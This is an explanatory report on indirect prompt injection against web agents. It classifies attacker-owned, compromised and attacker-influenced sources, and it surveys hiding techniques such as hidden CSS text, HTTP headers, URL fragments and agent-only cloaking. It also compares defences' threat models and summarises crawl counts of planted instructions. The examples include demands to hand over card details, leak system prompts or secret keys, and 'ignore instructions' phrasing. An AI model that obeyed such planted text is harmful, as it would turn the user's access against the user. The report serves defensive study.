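# Prompt injection through web content: attacker-owned, compromised and attacker-influenced sources

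## How text from the web reaches an agent, and who can write it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker writes instructions that end up in the model's input, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user or developer wanted. In a chatbot, the result is a bad answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as web search, a browser or a payment service. It can do more damage because it fills in forms, sends messages and spends money, often in accounts where the user is already logged in.

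The web suits prompt injection because agents go there for information and almost anyone can write there. Some attackers run their own sites, others break into somebody else's, and many need only an ordinary comment box. How much an attacker can do and which defences help depend a lot on which of these routes the attacker uses.

### From request to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room in Porto for two nights, at under €150 a night. The developer has already given the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for how the agent should behave. The model takes both the system prompt and the request as input and produces an action, in this case a search query. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the search and returns the results. The model picks a link, and the harness loads the page, converts it into a form the model can process, and returns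 that too. The cycle repeats until the agent has a confirmation number or gives up.

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, puts one turn of the cycle in symbols. At step $t$ the model $f$ receives the system prompt $p_s$, the user's prompt $p_u$ and an observation $o_t$ of the current page, and it outputs an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = f(p_s, p_u, o_t)$$

The agent executes $a_t$, which changes the website and yields a new observation $o_{t+1}$. Some frameworks also give the model the history of the interaction so far. The model's context is all the text and images it receives as input when it decides what to do next. Whoever wrote the page wrote part of $o_t$, and therefore part of the input to every decision the agent makes there. If the input includes the history, that text can still influence the agent after it moves to another site. The agent is working as intended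 here, because it has to read the page to find out what the room costs.

Some agents fetch web pages without opening a browser. Willison (2025) describes a web fetch tool for Anthropic's Claude models that retrieves the "full text content" from a web address. Anthropic's documentation warns against enabling the tool where the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. Anthropic's products differ in how they handle the fetched text. In independent test notes, rhyannonjoy found that this tool puts the content straight into the main model's context, whereas in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a separate model summarises the page first. In Claude Code, a planted sentence therefore reaches the main model only if the summary keeps it, though the summarising model is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

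### What the page becomes on the way in

A web page is a file of code that a browser turns into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM, and then into a picture. Agents can observe the page at any of these stages. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by the form of the page they mainly rely on. Vision-based agents get screenshots. DOM-based agents get the page's structure as text. A third group uses the accessibility tree, a compact outline of headings, links, buttons and labels that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software.

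*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page in all three forms. In the HTML, tags and attributes surround the text. The accessibility tree reduces the page to numbered lines, each giving an element's role and whether it is clickable. The screenshot shows the page as a visitor would see it. Mixtures are also common. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), some agents receive only a screenshot, while others also receive an indexed list of the elements they can click or type into.

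The form also determines how the agent acts on the page. With text, the harness numbers each element, the model outputs a number, and the harness clicks that element. With pictures, the model must output screen coordinates. Kang and colleagues point out that a vision-based agent may also have to scroll before a button further down the page enters its context, while a DOM-based agent may have had the button from the start.

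Developers picked these formats because they work, but the formats discard information about where content came from. A browser tracks which party each document came from and stops one party's code from reading or changing another's. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) argues that agents lose these protections by reusing views built for other consumers: screenshots for people, the DOM for scripts, and the accessibility tree for assistive software. Once the harness has flattened the page, a stranger's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both text, with no record of who supplied each.

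### One context, no reliable boundary

The flattened page then joins the system prompt and the user's request in a single context. A similar mixing of instructions and data makes SQL injection possible, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which part is data, so the database never runs input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent because they predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, without separating instructions from data. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

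Developers use special tags to mark each part of a model's input as the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool. Web pages arrive as tool output, which the model is trained to give no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise from this activity which tag surrounded a word. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. When text that sounded like a user was then put in tool tags, the classifier's probability for "user" was still between 79 and 88% in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion between user and tool text was lowest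 and 70% where it was highest.

So although the boundary is formally defined, the model relies heavily on how text sounds to identify who is speaking. Even so, current models often recognise planted instructions and refuse to follow them. According to Ye and colleagues, a model may refuse because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because it recognises a type of attack familiar from its training. They think existing defences mostly rely on the second kind of recognition, which gives less protection against new kinds of attack.

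The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first referred mainly to people typing hostile text into a model themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks in which the attacker does not interact with the model directly. The programmer Willison credits Greshake's team with naming this *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker plants an instruction in an outside source, the agent retrieves that source while serving an innocent user, and the agent follows the instruction as if it came from its user or developer. Greshake and colleagues observed that giving a model access to retrieved documents makes it harder to tell data from instructions, and they described what an attacker could gain, from stolen personal data to slanted summaries.

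*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a mismatch of authority. A web page's author may decide what the page contains, but has no authority to redefine the task of someone else's agent. The attack works when the agent fails to distinguish between the two.

An attacker can also steer the booking without an instruction, by posting a false price or an invented cancellation policy. An agent that relies on this information is doing exactly what its user asked. The wider term for both tactics is *external context injection*, which means placing content on an outside source so that an agent takes it into its context and is steered by it.

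### Text that no visitor sees

Greshake and colleagues found in early tests that instructions invisible to the user still affected Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser. A web page can hold such text in code comments, in the alternative text that describes images to people who cannot see them, and in metadata for search engines. Style rules can also hide text by stopping it from displaying, shrinking it to a pixel, moving it off the screen or matching its colour to the background. Whether any of this text reaches a model depends on how the page is converted into the model's input.

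In a small test reported in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it for AI systems. The instructions included emailing configuration files to an outside address and telling the user that the £52 subscription was free. Five were invisible to visitors, and the sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. Saxton's agents received the page through a text extractor, which keeps the text inside a page's elements and ignores the style rules. The extractor dropped the two instructions placed in a code comment and an image's alternative text. The other four reached the agents as ordinary page text, with nothing to distinguish them from the information about bin collections.

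A different conversion would have let a different set through. In the table below, the extracted-text column shows Saxton's result. The other columns are based on how each format normally works, and individual products may differ.

| Where the instruction sat | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | arrives | absent | absent | absent |
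| Block styled not to display | arrives | arrives | absent | absent |
| White text on white | arrives | arrives | arrives | absent |
| Alternative text of an image | arrives | absent | arrives | absent |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | arrives | arrives | absent | absent |
| Visible note to AI assistants | arrives | arrives | arrives | arrives |

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the agent gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. This was one page and one person's home system, so it is weak evidence of how often agents obey such instructions, but clearer evidence of what text reaches them. Despite the refusals, Saxton cautiously concludes that the next page will be worded differently and that a refusal that depends on the model's choice is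 not a control.

Saxton's extractor dropped the code comment, but a coding agent can easily receive one from GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. GitHub never displays such comments in its discussion threads, but the agent often reads a thread's raw text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) treats these comments as the main carrier of hidden text there. Instructions can also be hidden in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends along with a page and that a browser never shows. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found headers to be a common hiding place, although an instruction in a header reaches only agents whose harness passes on the server's raw response.

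The conversion that lets the least through may not be the safest. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages with planted instructions, the models followed those instructions most often on plain text and less often when the markup was included. The researchers' explanation is that the markup shows the model that the text was hidden, which makes it suspicious. Some of the difference arose because the longer inputs overflowed the context of some models and produced errors. Still, a plain-text extractor lets in much of the hidden text and removes the evidence that anyone hid it.

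### One hotel booking, three kinds of source

While booking the room in Porto, the agent reads a sentence telling any AI assistant to enter the guest's card details into a form at an outside address before it confirms the booking. The same wording can appear in three quite different situations.

An *attacker-owned source* is a site or page whose operator is the attacker. On a fake booking site, for example, the attacker registered the address and built the pages, and so controls every price, photograph, button and header. A real hotel that plants instructions on its own website so that agents will favour it over its neighbours is also an attacker-owned source. The attacker still needs the agent to visit this site rather than a well-known one. Until it does, there is no *exposure*, which is the event of planted content reaching the agent's context.

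A *compromised source* is one that an attacker has altered without permission. It can be a website, a feed, a database or an agent's own stored memory. Suppose the hotel is honest and has had a website for years, but last week someone got hold of the password and added the sentence to the booking page. Guests and search engines already trust the site, and a careful user who checked the address would find nothing wrong, because it is the hotel's real one.

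In the remaining situation, the agent is reading guest reviews of a hotel on a large, real booking site, and one of the reviews contains the sentence. The site is an *attacker-influenced source*, meaning an honest party's site on which the attacker writes through ordinary, permitted means such as reviews, comments, forum posts or wiki edits. *Conartist* (2026), a study of automated attacks on computer-using agents, includes this scenario, with a review on an existing hotel or restaurant listing, and keeps it separate from one in which the attacker publishes a web page that the agent later finds.

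A reviewer on a booking site controls little more than the text of a review. Booking sites have long removed anything from that text that could run as code, which works against older attacks. Iqbal points out that this filtering fails against prompt injection because a plain sentence contains no code, so it gets through, and the agent can then use the user's authority to do things that a script would have been blocked from doing.

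The three situations differ in how the attacker gained the ability to write, which someone studying pages from the outside often cannot see. Khodayari and colleagues sort the instructions they found by who introduced them: the site's operator, the contributor of a listing, or a user leaving a comment. This identifies contributed text fairly well, but it cannot distinguish a hostile owner from an honest owner whose site was compromised, because text in the operator's part of the page looks the same whether the operator or an intruder put it there.

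### Cases between the types

An attacker can also put text on an honest site by buying space through an advertising network, because the site displays whatever the network delivers. *AdInject* (2025) studies this as a way to reach web agents. Like reviews, advertisements count as attacker-influenced sources because the attacker uses permitted means to write on someone else's site. Unlike a reviewer, an advertiser can pay for exposure and gets a designed box with a link.

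Third-party scripts are harder to classify. A hotel's page may load a booking widget, a chat window and a visitor counter, each from a different company, and each can bring in content from other companies that the hotel has never heard of. Iqbal cites figures showing that third parties appear on 92% of pages and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. If an intruder has altered the widget company's code, the widget is a compromised source, even though nobody touched the hotel's own server. If the company itself is hostile, its widget resembles a review in that the hotel allowed it on the page, but a script can also rewrite the rest of the page, which gives the company almost as much control as the site's owner. Browsers are little help in telling third-party content from the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that standard browser attribution credited 58.7%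 of third-party elements to the site itself.

Job postings, marketplace offers and a hotel's own entry on a booking site count here as attacker-influenced, because a platform hosts them and allows outsiders to write them. These outsiders can fill a whole page, compared with a paragraph for a commenter, and readers expect the page to give its writer's side. Wang and colleagues study a provider that can write only the content attached to its own offer and uses that content to make the user's assistant promote the offer.

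In the most unusual cases, the injected text is not on any page. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) showed that an attacker can add an instruction after the # sign in an honest site's address. Browsers use that part of the address locally and never send it to the server, so the site's owner cannot detect the instruction. Some AI browsers, however, passed the full address to their assistant, including the instruction. The attacker does not need to own the site, breach it or post anything on it. The attacker controls only the link, so the place to look for the attacker is wherever the user or agent found it.

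Microsoft (2026) found companies using a similar trick commercially. Over 60 days, it collected 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all in links that open a well-known AI assistant with a message already filled in. A typical link sits behind a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's own site, and the message asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The text enters the context as the user's own message, so even a model that separated user text from web text perfectly would accept it. If the assistant stores the request, the attacker-owned page has compromised a second source, the user's saved memory, which continues to affect later conversations. Many of these companies' sites also have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

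## What each kind of attacker controls: the threat models compared

The agent booking a room in Porto can find the same sentence about card details on a fake booking site, on a real hotel's hacked page or in a guest review. The three attackers differ in how much money or effort they spent placing the sentence, how many agents will read it and how soon someone will remove it. The table gives the usual case for each. Breaches vary the most, because an intruder may gain control of anything from one editable field to the whole server.

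| | Attacker-owned | Compromised | Attacker-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A domain name and hosting | A stolen password or an unpatched flaw, plus legal risk | Usually a free account |
| Control of the page | Code, headers, layout, scripts and text | Anything from one field to the whole site | A text field, sometimes images; a full entry for sellers |
| Different content for agents and people | Yes | Yes, with access to the server or its scripts | No, though the text can address agents only |
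| Getting the agent to visit | Search manipulation, lookalike addresses, planted links | The site's existing traffic | The attacker picks a page that agents already read |
| How long it lasts | As long as the attacker keeps the site up | Until the owner notices | Until someone deletes it or newer posts bury it |
| Who can remove it | The hosting company or domain registrar | The owner | The platform, sometimes other users |
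| Borrowed reputation | None, unless the site imitates another | All of the victim's | Some of the platform's |

### Cost, traffic and control

An owned site is cheap to set up, and most of the effort goes into attracting agents. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who builds whole public pages and may use redirects or search manipulation to get agents to fetch them. It also mentions lookalike addresses, and assistants that automatically preview any link in a conversation, so that the attacker only has to get the link mentioned.

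An attacker who posts comments on an existing site can reach the visitors it already has. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of fabricated reviews, the attacker first works out which review sites, forums and listing pages agents consult for a given type of service. A good choice can put the attacker's text in front of agents often. The study cites measurements in which research agents retrieved the same user-written page in up to 48% of queries on a topic. An intruder can also reach a site's existing visitors, but has to break in first.

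A site's owner controls more of the page than someone who can only post on it. In *WAInjectBench*, a malicious owner can add pop-ups, insert HTML and alter the page's raw pixels, while a malicious user can only post text or upload images. Commenters also cannot change HTTP headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found more than half of the operator-written instructions in their web crawl. The owner's control probably also makes an attack more convincing. An owner can build a checkout in which the request for card details looks like the normal next step, whereas a reviewer has to make the same request in a review.

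### One page for people, another for agents

An owner can also show agents a page that people never see, which is called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how the server checks each request for signs of an agent: traces left by browser automation software, an internet address in a data centre, mouse movements no person would make, or the user-agent string that identifies the visitor's software. Some AI companies publish these details for their agents. If the visitor appears to be an agent, the server sends the hostile version of the page. Other visitors get the harmless one.

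Zychlinski tried this on an internal website that showed people software documentation but showed agents a demand to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used a single page and models from 2025, so it shows that the trick can work but is weak evidence of how often it would work now. In a simpler version, the security company SPLX served altered pages to AI crawlers using one rule that matched the visitor's user-agent string, a check that The Hacker News (2025) called trivial.

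Cloaking makes an attack hard to investigate, since a user who opens the page to see what went wrong finds nothing. It also hides attacks from researchers. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their crawl would miss instructions a site serves only to particular agents.

A commenter cannot do this, because the platform sends the same comment to everyone. The closest substitute is to write a condition into the comment. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction that applies only if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. An agent that is only summarising the invoice would do nothing unusual, so a quick test could easily miss the attack, although a moderator could still read the instruction.

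### Removal and reputation

Nobody has good figures for how long planted text lasts on each kind of source. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older Internet Archive copies of pages that carried instructions in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an instruction then. Since site operators had written about four fifths of the instructions in that crawl, the figure mostly describes operators' own pages. It also leaves out any instructions that were added and removed before October, as those in comments would be on a well-moderated site.

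There is some evidence that instructions also disappear from pages. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, they no longer found about 34% of the instructions that had been in ordinary HTML elements. Some had disappeared with expired listings or edited forms, but others may still have been there for visitors that did not look like the researchers' automated browser.

The three sources also differ in who has a reason to remove the malicious content. A hotel that discovers a breach will want to fix it, and a platform can delete a review in seconds once it knows about it. The owner of a hostile site has no reason to remove the content, so outsiders have to persuade the hosting company or registrar to take the site down. Until then the page stays up, though search engines and browsers can steer visitors away from it.

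An attacker's new domain starts with no reputation, while a breached hotel site still has the hotel's. People trust a review more than an unknown site but less than the site hosting it, because they know a stranger wrote it. An agent that receives the page as flattened text may not make that distinction. Restricting an agent to a list of well-known sites therefore blocks most attacker-owned sites but does little about compromised sites or attacker-influenced content such as reviews.

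### Exposure, uptake and harm

For an attack to succeed, the planted content has to reach the agent's context, the agent has to act on it, and the agent needs enough power to do the damage the attacker wants. Call these events $E$ (exposure), $U$ (uptake) and $H$ (harm). The chance that all three happen is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(E) \times P(U \mid E) \times P(H \mid U)$$

The last factor depends heavily on what the user has allowed the agent to do. An attacker can get an agent to pay a fraudulent bill if the agent has a saved card and no confirmation step, but not if it can only read and summarise.

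Experiments often fix the first factor, exposure. Lan and colleagues, for example, tell their agent to summarise the attacker's page, which sets exposure to 1. A high attack success rate in such a test is evidence about uptake and harm, but not about how often an agent would have come across the page on its own.

As an invented example, suppose agents make 100,000 hotel bookings in Porto in a month, and half of the agents that accept a planted instruction have the powers needed to carry it out.

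| Source | Exposure | Uptake | Harm | Product | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake booking site | 0.2% | 30% | 50% | 0.03% | 30 |
| Review on a popular page | 20% | 0.3% | 50% | 0.03% | 30 |
| Breach of the same popular page | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 3,000 |

Few agents visit the fake site, but its owner controls everything they see there. The review reaches a hundred times as many agents but works on a share one hundredth as large, so each attack ends up with 30 victims. An intruder who takes over the popular page has the review's audience and as much control as the fake site's owner, and would have 3,000 victims if the breach lasted all month. Even if the popular page's owner fixed the breach after one day, there would be about 100.

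Attacks that cause the same total harm can need different remedies. A search engine that drops the fake site from its results nearly eliminates the first attack but doesn't affect the second, while better moderation does the reverse. Asking the user to confirm every payment reduces harm from all three.

The example overstates the reviewer's chance of causing harm by giving every attacker the same 50%. A fake booking site can collect card details through its own form, but a reviewer has to get the agent to send them elsewhere or post them where the reviewer can read them. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes the second option, in which a planted product review tells the agent to reply to it with the user's card details. This adds a step that the agent can refuse or a safeguard can block.

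### What published threat models include

A threat model states what the attacker can do and whom the defender trusts. Two papers can reach very different conclusions about the safety of the same agent just because they assume different attackers.

Lan and colleagues assume an outside attacker who controls the HTML, metadata and headers of whole public pages but has no access to the agent's code or the user's messages. Zychlinski's attacker also runs server-side code that distinguishes agents from human visitors. Both models describe an attacker-owned source, but they would apply equally well to an intruder with full control of someone else's server, although neither covers how the intruder got in. Lan and colleagues mention compromised advertising networks and user-generated content as other ways to plant the same malicious text.

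Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, a defence for agents that operate graphical interfaces, instead divide each page in two. In their notation, the observation $o_t$ consists of a trusted part $o_t^{\mathsf{T}}$ and an untrusted part $o_t^{\mathsf{U}}$:

$$o_t = (o_t^{\mathsf{T}}, o_t^{\mathsf{U}})$$

On a shopping site, the buttons and field labels belong to the trusted part, $o_t^{\mathsf{T}}$, while customer reviews and third-party advertisements belong to the untrusted part, $o_t^{\mathsf{U}}$. The attacker may choose the text, images, layout and interactive elements of $o_t^{\mathsf{U}}$, and may know how the defence works and adapt to it, but cannot change $o_t^{\mathsf{T}}$. Most real reviewers control less than this, since a review form rarely lets anyone add buttons. The threat model doesn't cover an intruder with the hotel's password, who can write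 in $o_t^{\mathsf{T}}$.

A defender could apply the division even to an untrusted site by putting every element of the page in $o_t^{\mathsf{U}}$. But the agent would then have no reliable labels for distinguishing the button that cancels a booking from the one that pays for it. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by trusting the application's developer.

Trusting the site in this way means making the *honest-owner assumption*, that the site's operator puts nothing hostile in the parts of the page it controls. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explicitly bases a defence on this assumption, hiding untrusted parts of a page from the agent. Content counts as untrusted if the owner cannot vouch for it, even if the owner fetched it from elsewhere, as with other companies' listings.

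Several other defences rest on much the same assumption. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trust site owners and name commenters, reviewers, advertisers, sellers, forum users and people who file issue reports as the attackers. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) lists similar attackers and explicitly trusts the website's backend. Villa and Tan protect users only on benign sites. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks, also covers only legitimate websites, where its attacker posts comments or buys advertisements but cannot run code.

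Iqbal also assumes an honest site, but trusts the other companies on the page less. A promotional note counts as untrusted if someone tampers with the feed it comes from and an honest company's widget copies it into the hotel's page. Everything in a third party's embedded frame is also untrusted. Iqbal leaves out hostile scripts that run in the hotel's page and can do the damage without an agent's help.

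| Assumption | Attacker-owned | Compromised | Attacker-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider controls whole pages (Lan and colleagues, Zychlinski) | Included | Fits a full takeover | Outside the main model |
| Trusted and untrusted parts (Choudhary and colleagues) | Excluded while the developer is trusted | Included only if the altered part carries an untrusted label | Included |
| Honest owner (Nikolić and colleagues, Piet and colleagues, Villa and Tan) | Excluded | Excluded if the attacker alters the owner's part | Included |
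| Honest owner, suspect third parties (Iqbal) | Excluded | Third-party feeds and frames included, the site itself excluded | Included if a third party's script or frame delivers it |

### The case for trusting the owner

Nikolić and colleagues argue that any guarantee requires trusting something. An agent has to learn what a page's controls do, and the site's owner is the natural source. The owner also knows which parts of the page hold other people's text. An *active* honest owner labels those parts for the agent. A *passive* honest owner does nothing extra, so the defence has to work out the labels itself.

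Piet and colleagues add that a company that attacked its own customers' agents would damage its reputation, so it has little reason to try. Nikolić and colleagues think this reasoning applies to much of what people do online, because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They suggest using their defence on a list of trusted domains and ordinary filters elsewhere. They also argue that visiting an openly malicious site is unsafe with or without their defence, since such a page can do harm as soon as it loads.

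These reasons are good for a bank or a large shop but weaker for an agent searching the open web. Half of all traffic still goes to other domains, and an agent comparing forty small hotels may spend most of its time on them. Someone who registered a domain last week has no reputation to lose. On such sites the proposal leaves the agent with only ordinary filters, which carry no guarantee, even though the attacker there controls the most.

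Reputation may not deter milder manipulation either, because a site owner can try to steer someone else's agent and still consider itself honest. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught asking AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources were real businesses that presumably saw the practice as marketing. Site operators also wrote most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, although many of these were defensive, such as requests not to copy personal information.

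An agent that follows a hostile page's instructions can give the page access that it would not get from an ordinary visit. Browsers normally stop a malicious page in one tab from reading the user's email in another, but the agent can open the email itself and send the contents back. This weakens the argument about pages that do harm on loading.

Breaches expose a different weakness. The honest-owner assumption is that the owner means no harm and that everything in the owner's part of the page came from the owner. After a breach, the first part can be true while the second is false. The hotel is still honest, its address is still on the trusted list, and the text on its booking page is still labeled safe for the agent, even if an attacker wrote it. The label then helps the attacker, who, as Chang and colleagues note, may escape restrictions that apply only to untrusted sources.

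Nikolić and colleagues make the site responsible for preventing flaws that let a reviewer's text escape its labelled region, and exclude such flaws from their threat model. Villa and Tan likewise exclude attackers who can run arbitrary code on the trusted site. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave the user dependent on the site's security. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked a single untrusted element as trusted, the success rate of their test attacks rose from zero to 6%. An attacker who took over the site could make every trusted label wrong.

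### Instructions and false data

All of this applies to planted instructions. The other tactic is to plant false data, as when the fake Porto site advertises a room that does not exist.

Piet and colleagues use a shopping task to show what their threat model covers. A user asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. If a review of a $2,000 pair contains an instruction to ignore the budget and buy them, it counts as an attack on the agent. Fake praise for the second-best pair under $200 falls outside the threat model because it could also fool a human shopper.

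However, an instruction can change the result of the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. Piet and colleagues distinguish *control-flow hijacking*, where the agent does something unrelated, such as wiring money, from *outcome manipulation*, where it continues the user's task but reaches the result the attacker wants. For example, a seller's hidden instruction might make the agent buy a copy instead of the watch the user wanted. Nikolić and colleagues describe a review that tells the model to report all of a product's reviews as positive, so the planted instruction produces false data.

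Whether a sentence is an instruction to the agent can depend on the user's request. Chang and colleagues use the example of a document that says to send the completed report to an address below. That sentence is information to pass on if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter needs the user's request as well as the sentence to distinguish these cases.

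There are practical reasons to exclude ordinary deception from a threat model. Villa and Tan's defence limits an agent to the actions its task requires, but a shopping task requires choosing a product after reading reviews, so these limits can't stop false reviews from misleading the agent. Villa and Tan regard fake reviews as a moderation problem older than web agents. Piet and colleagues call misinformation a problem of "information integrity" and want separate tools to check content. The exclusion is reasonable when stating what a particular defence guarantees, because a system that blocks unauthorised payments can't be expected to judge whether a hotel review is accurate.

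Comparing an agent with a human reader is a poor guide to the user's overall risk, though, because sometimes no human will read the page. SPLX's test sites served altered content to AI crawlers and the normal page to people. The attack needed no instruction, and the altered content might well have deceived people too if they had seen it. *Voluntary Servitude* uses fabricated reviews that exploit models' deference to institutions, and its attacker aims one set of comments at every request in a service category. Text written to suit a model's habits may also work better on agents than on people, but only a test on both could show whether it does.

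False data is especially dangerous on a compromised source. Suppose an intruder changes only the bank account number on a supplier's payment page. A user then tells an agent to pay an invoice using the details on the supplier's website. The agent goes to the correct website, finds no suspicious instructions, and sends the money to the intruder.

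## What scans of the public web have found

The number of planted instructions on the web partly determines how often agents encounter them. Several teams have tried to count them, mostly by searching Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of billions of web pages. These scans can find instructions but not planted false data, because an invented room price looks like any other price.

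### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count. They processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a server name such as www.example.com, so a large site can have several.) They also took 3,346 matching snapshots from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan IP addresses and so find servers that no page links to.

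The researchers searched for 3,963 fixed phrases because running a language model on every page would have cost too much. They collected wordings from published attacks, academic papers and industry reports, then varied them, for example by replacing "ignore" with "forget" or "instructions" with "commands". Their algorithm searches for all the phrases in a single pass through each page, so a long list takes little more time than a short one.

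The search returned 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and surrounding code, checked examples in a browser and kept the text that functioned as an instruction to a model. That left 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The reviewers discarded more than half of the matches from Common Crawl.

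They accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine without checking it by hand, reasoning that ordinary web traffic has no use for such phrases there. That assumption is reasonable, but just over half the total count, 7,887 instances, depends on it.

Instructions of this kind were rare. The crawl contained them on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). Censys and Shodan raise the number of hosts to 2,042, but their results can't be used to estimate the rate because the searches returned only matching pages. At rates this low, most alerts from even a fairly accurate detector would be false.

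### Who wrote them

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl instructions by who had introduced them. The breakdown varies considerably depending on what one counts.

| Who introduced the text | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Instances per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 (77.4%) | 179 (62.8%) | 54 |
| Contributor of a listing or similar | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 (21.3%) | 25 (8.8%) | 85 |
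| User leaving a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 (1.3%) | 81 (28.4%) | 3 |

Commenters account for a very small share of the injected instructions but more than a quarter of the affected sites. This is because commenters usually add one instruction at a time, while a site operator who adds a line to a page template puts it on every page that uses the template, and an employer can post hundreds of job advertisements with the same text on one job board.

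The page count best indicates how likely a random archived page is to contain an instruction, while the host count is better for judging how many sites are affected. The instance count mostly reflects copying, and a single host had 2,180 instances.

Copying can distort the host count too. In the combined data from all three sources, 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts contain the same template, nearly always once per host, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever. Only 285 hosts came from the crawl, so most of the 1,018 must have come from Censys and Shodan. One operator with many servers, or a configuration file that people pass around, could account for half the hosts in the study.

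These counts don't reflect how many people or agents visit each page. The researchers found that injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards and shops had elevated rates even among fairly popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had low rates. An agent that books flights on well-known sites is therefore probably safer than the average suggests, and one that reads job advertisements is probably less safe.

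Many of the operators in the "site operator" row are honest people trying to keep AI companies away from their work, so the row is not a count of attacker-owned sites. It would also include anything an intruder wrote, so the scan gives no estimate of how many sources are compromised. In one case, 1,262 instances on a single host are instructions for the model to send the user to a different domain. The owner may have moved to a new address, or someone may have broken in to divert the site's visitors.

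The purpose of an instruction is a hint about whether the site's owner or an intruder added it. A demand not to train AI on the site's articles, for example, helps the owner, and an intruder would have little reason to add it.

### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning and labelled each group with one or more purposes, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

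| Purpose | What the text typically asks of the model | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Output random numbers, nonsense or endless repetition | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Leave personal details or copyrighted text alone | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot detection | Use a set phrase or visit a trap page that reveals an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop its instructions, with no identifiable aim | 2,632 | 121 |
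| Reputation | Praise a product, cite a page or favour a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal its system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but much of it is probably meant as defense. Given the study's total of 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have carried both disruptive and data-protection text. One example instructs the model to return random numbers, then states that anyone who trains AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author seems to be an annoyed site owner trying to spoil scraped data. The text in the study mainly targets crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk, rather than agents acting for a user.

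The reputation group poses a greater risk to someone whose agent is choosing a product. It includes 1,040 instances that promote a product or other content, 502 that demand a positive review, and 48 that promote a job candidate to hiring software. These instructions could succeed without anyone noticing, because the agent's recommendation would still look normal to the user.

Openly destructive text is rarer. The researchers found 157 instances with commands to do things such as delete files or wipe database tables. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system prompt and four target secrets such as access keys. One is an instruction to email a limerick about cheese and the model's prompt data to an outside address.

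About 99% of the instructions tell the model outright to drop its current task, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. This is partly because the search looked for phrases about ignoring instructions. It would miss a polite note suggesting that assistants confirm bookings on another site.

### Where the text sits and how long it stays

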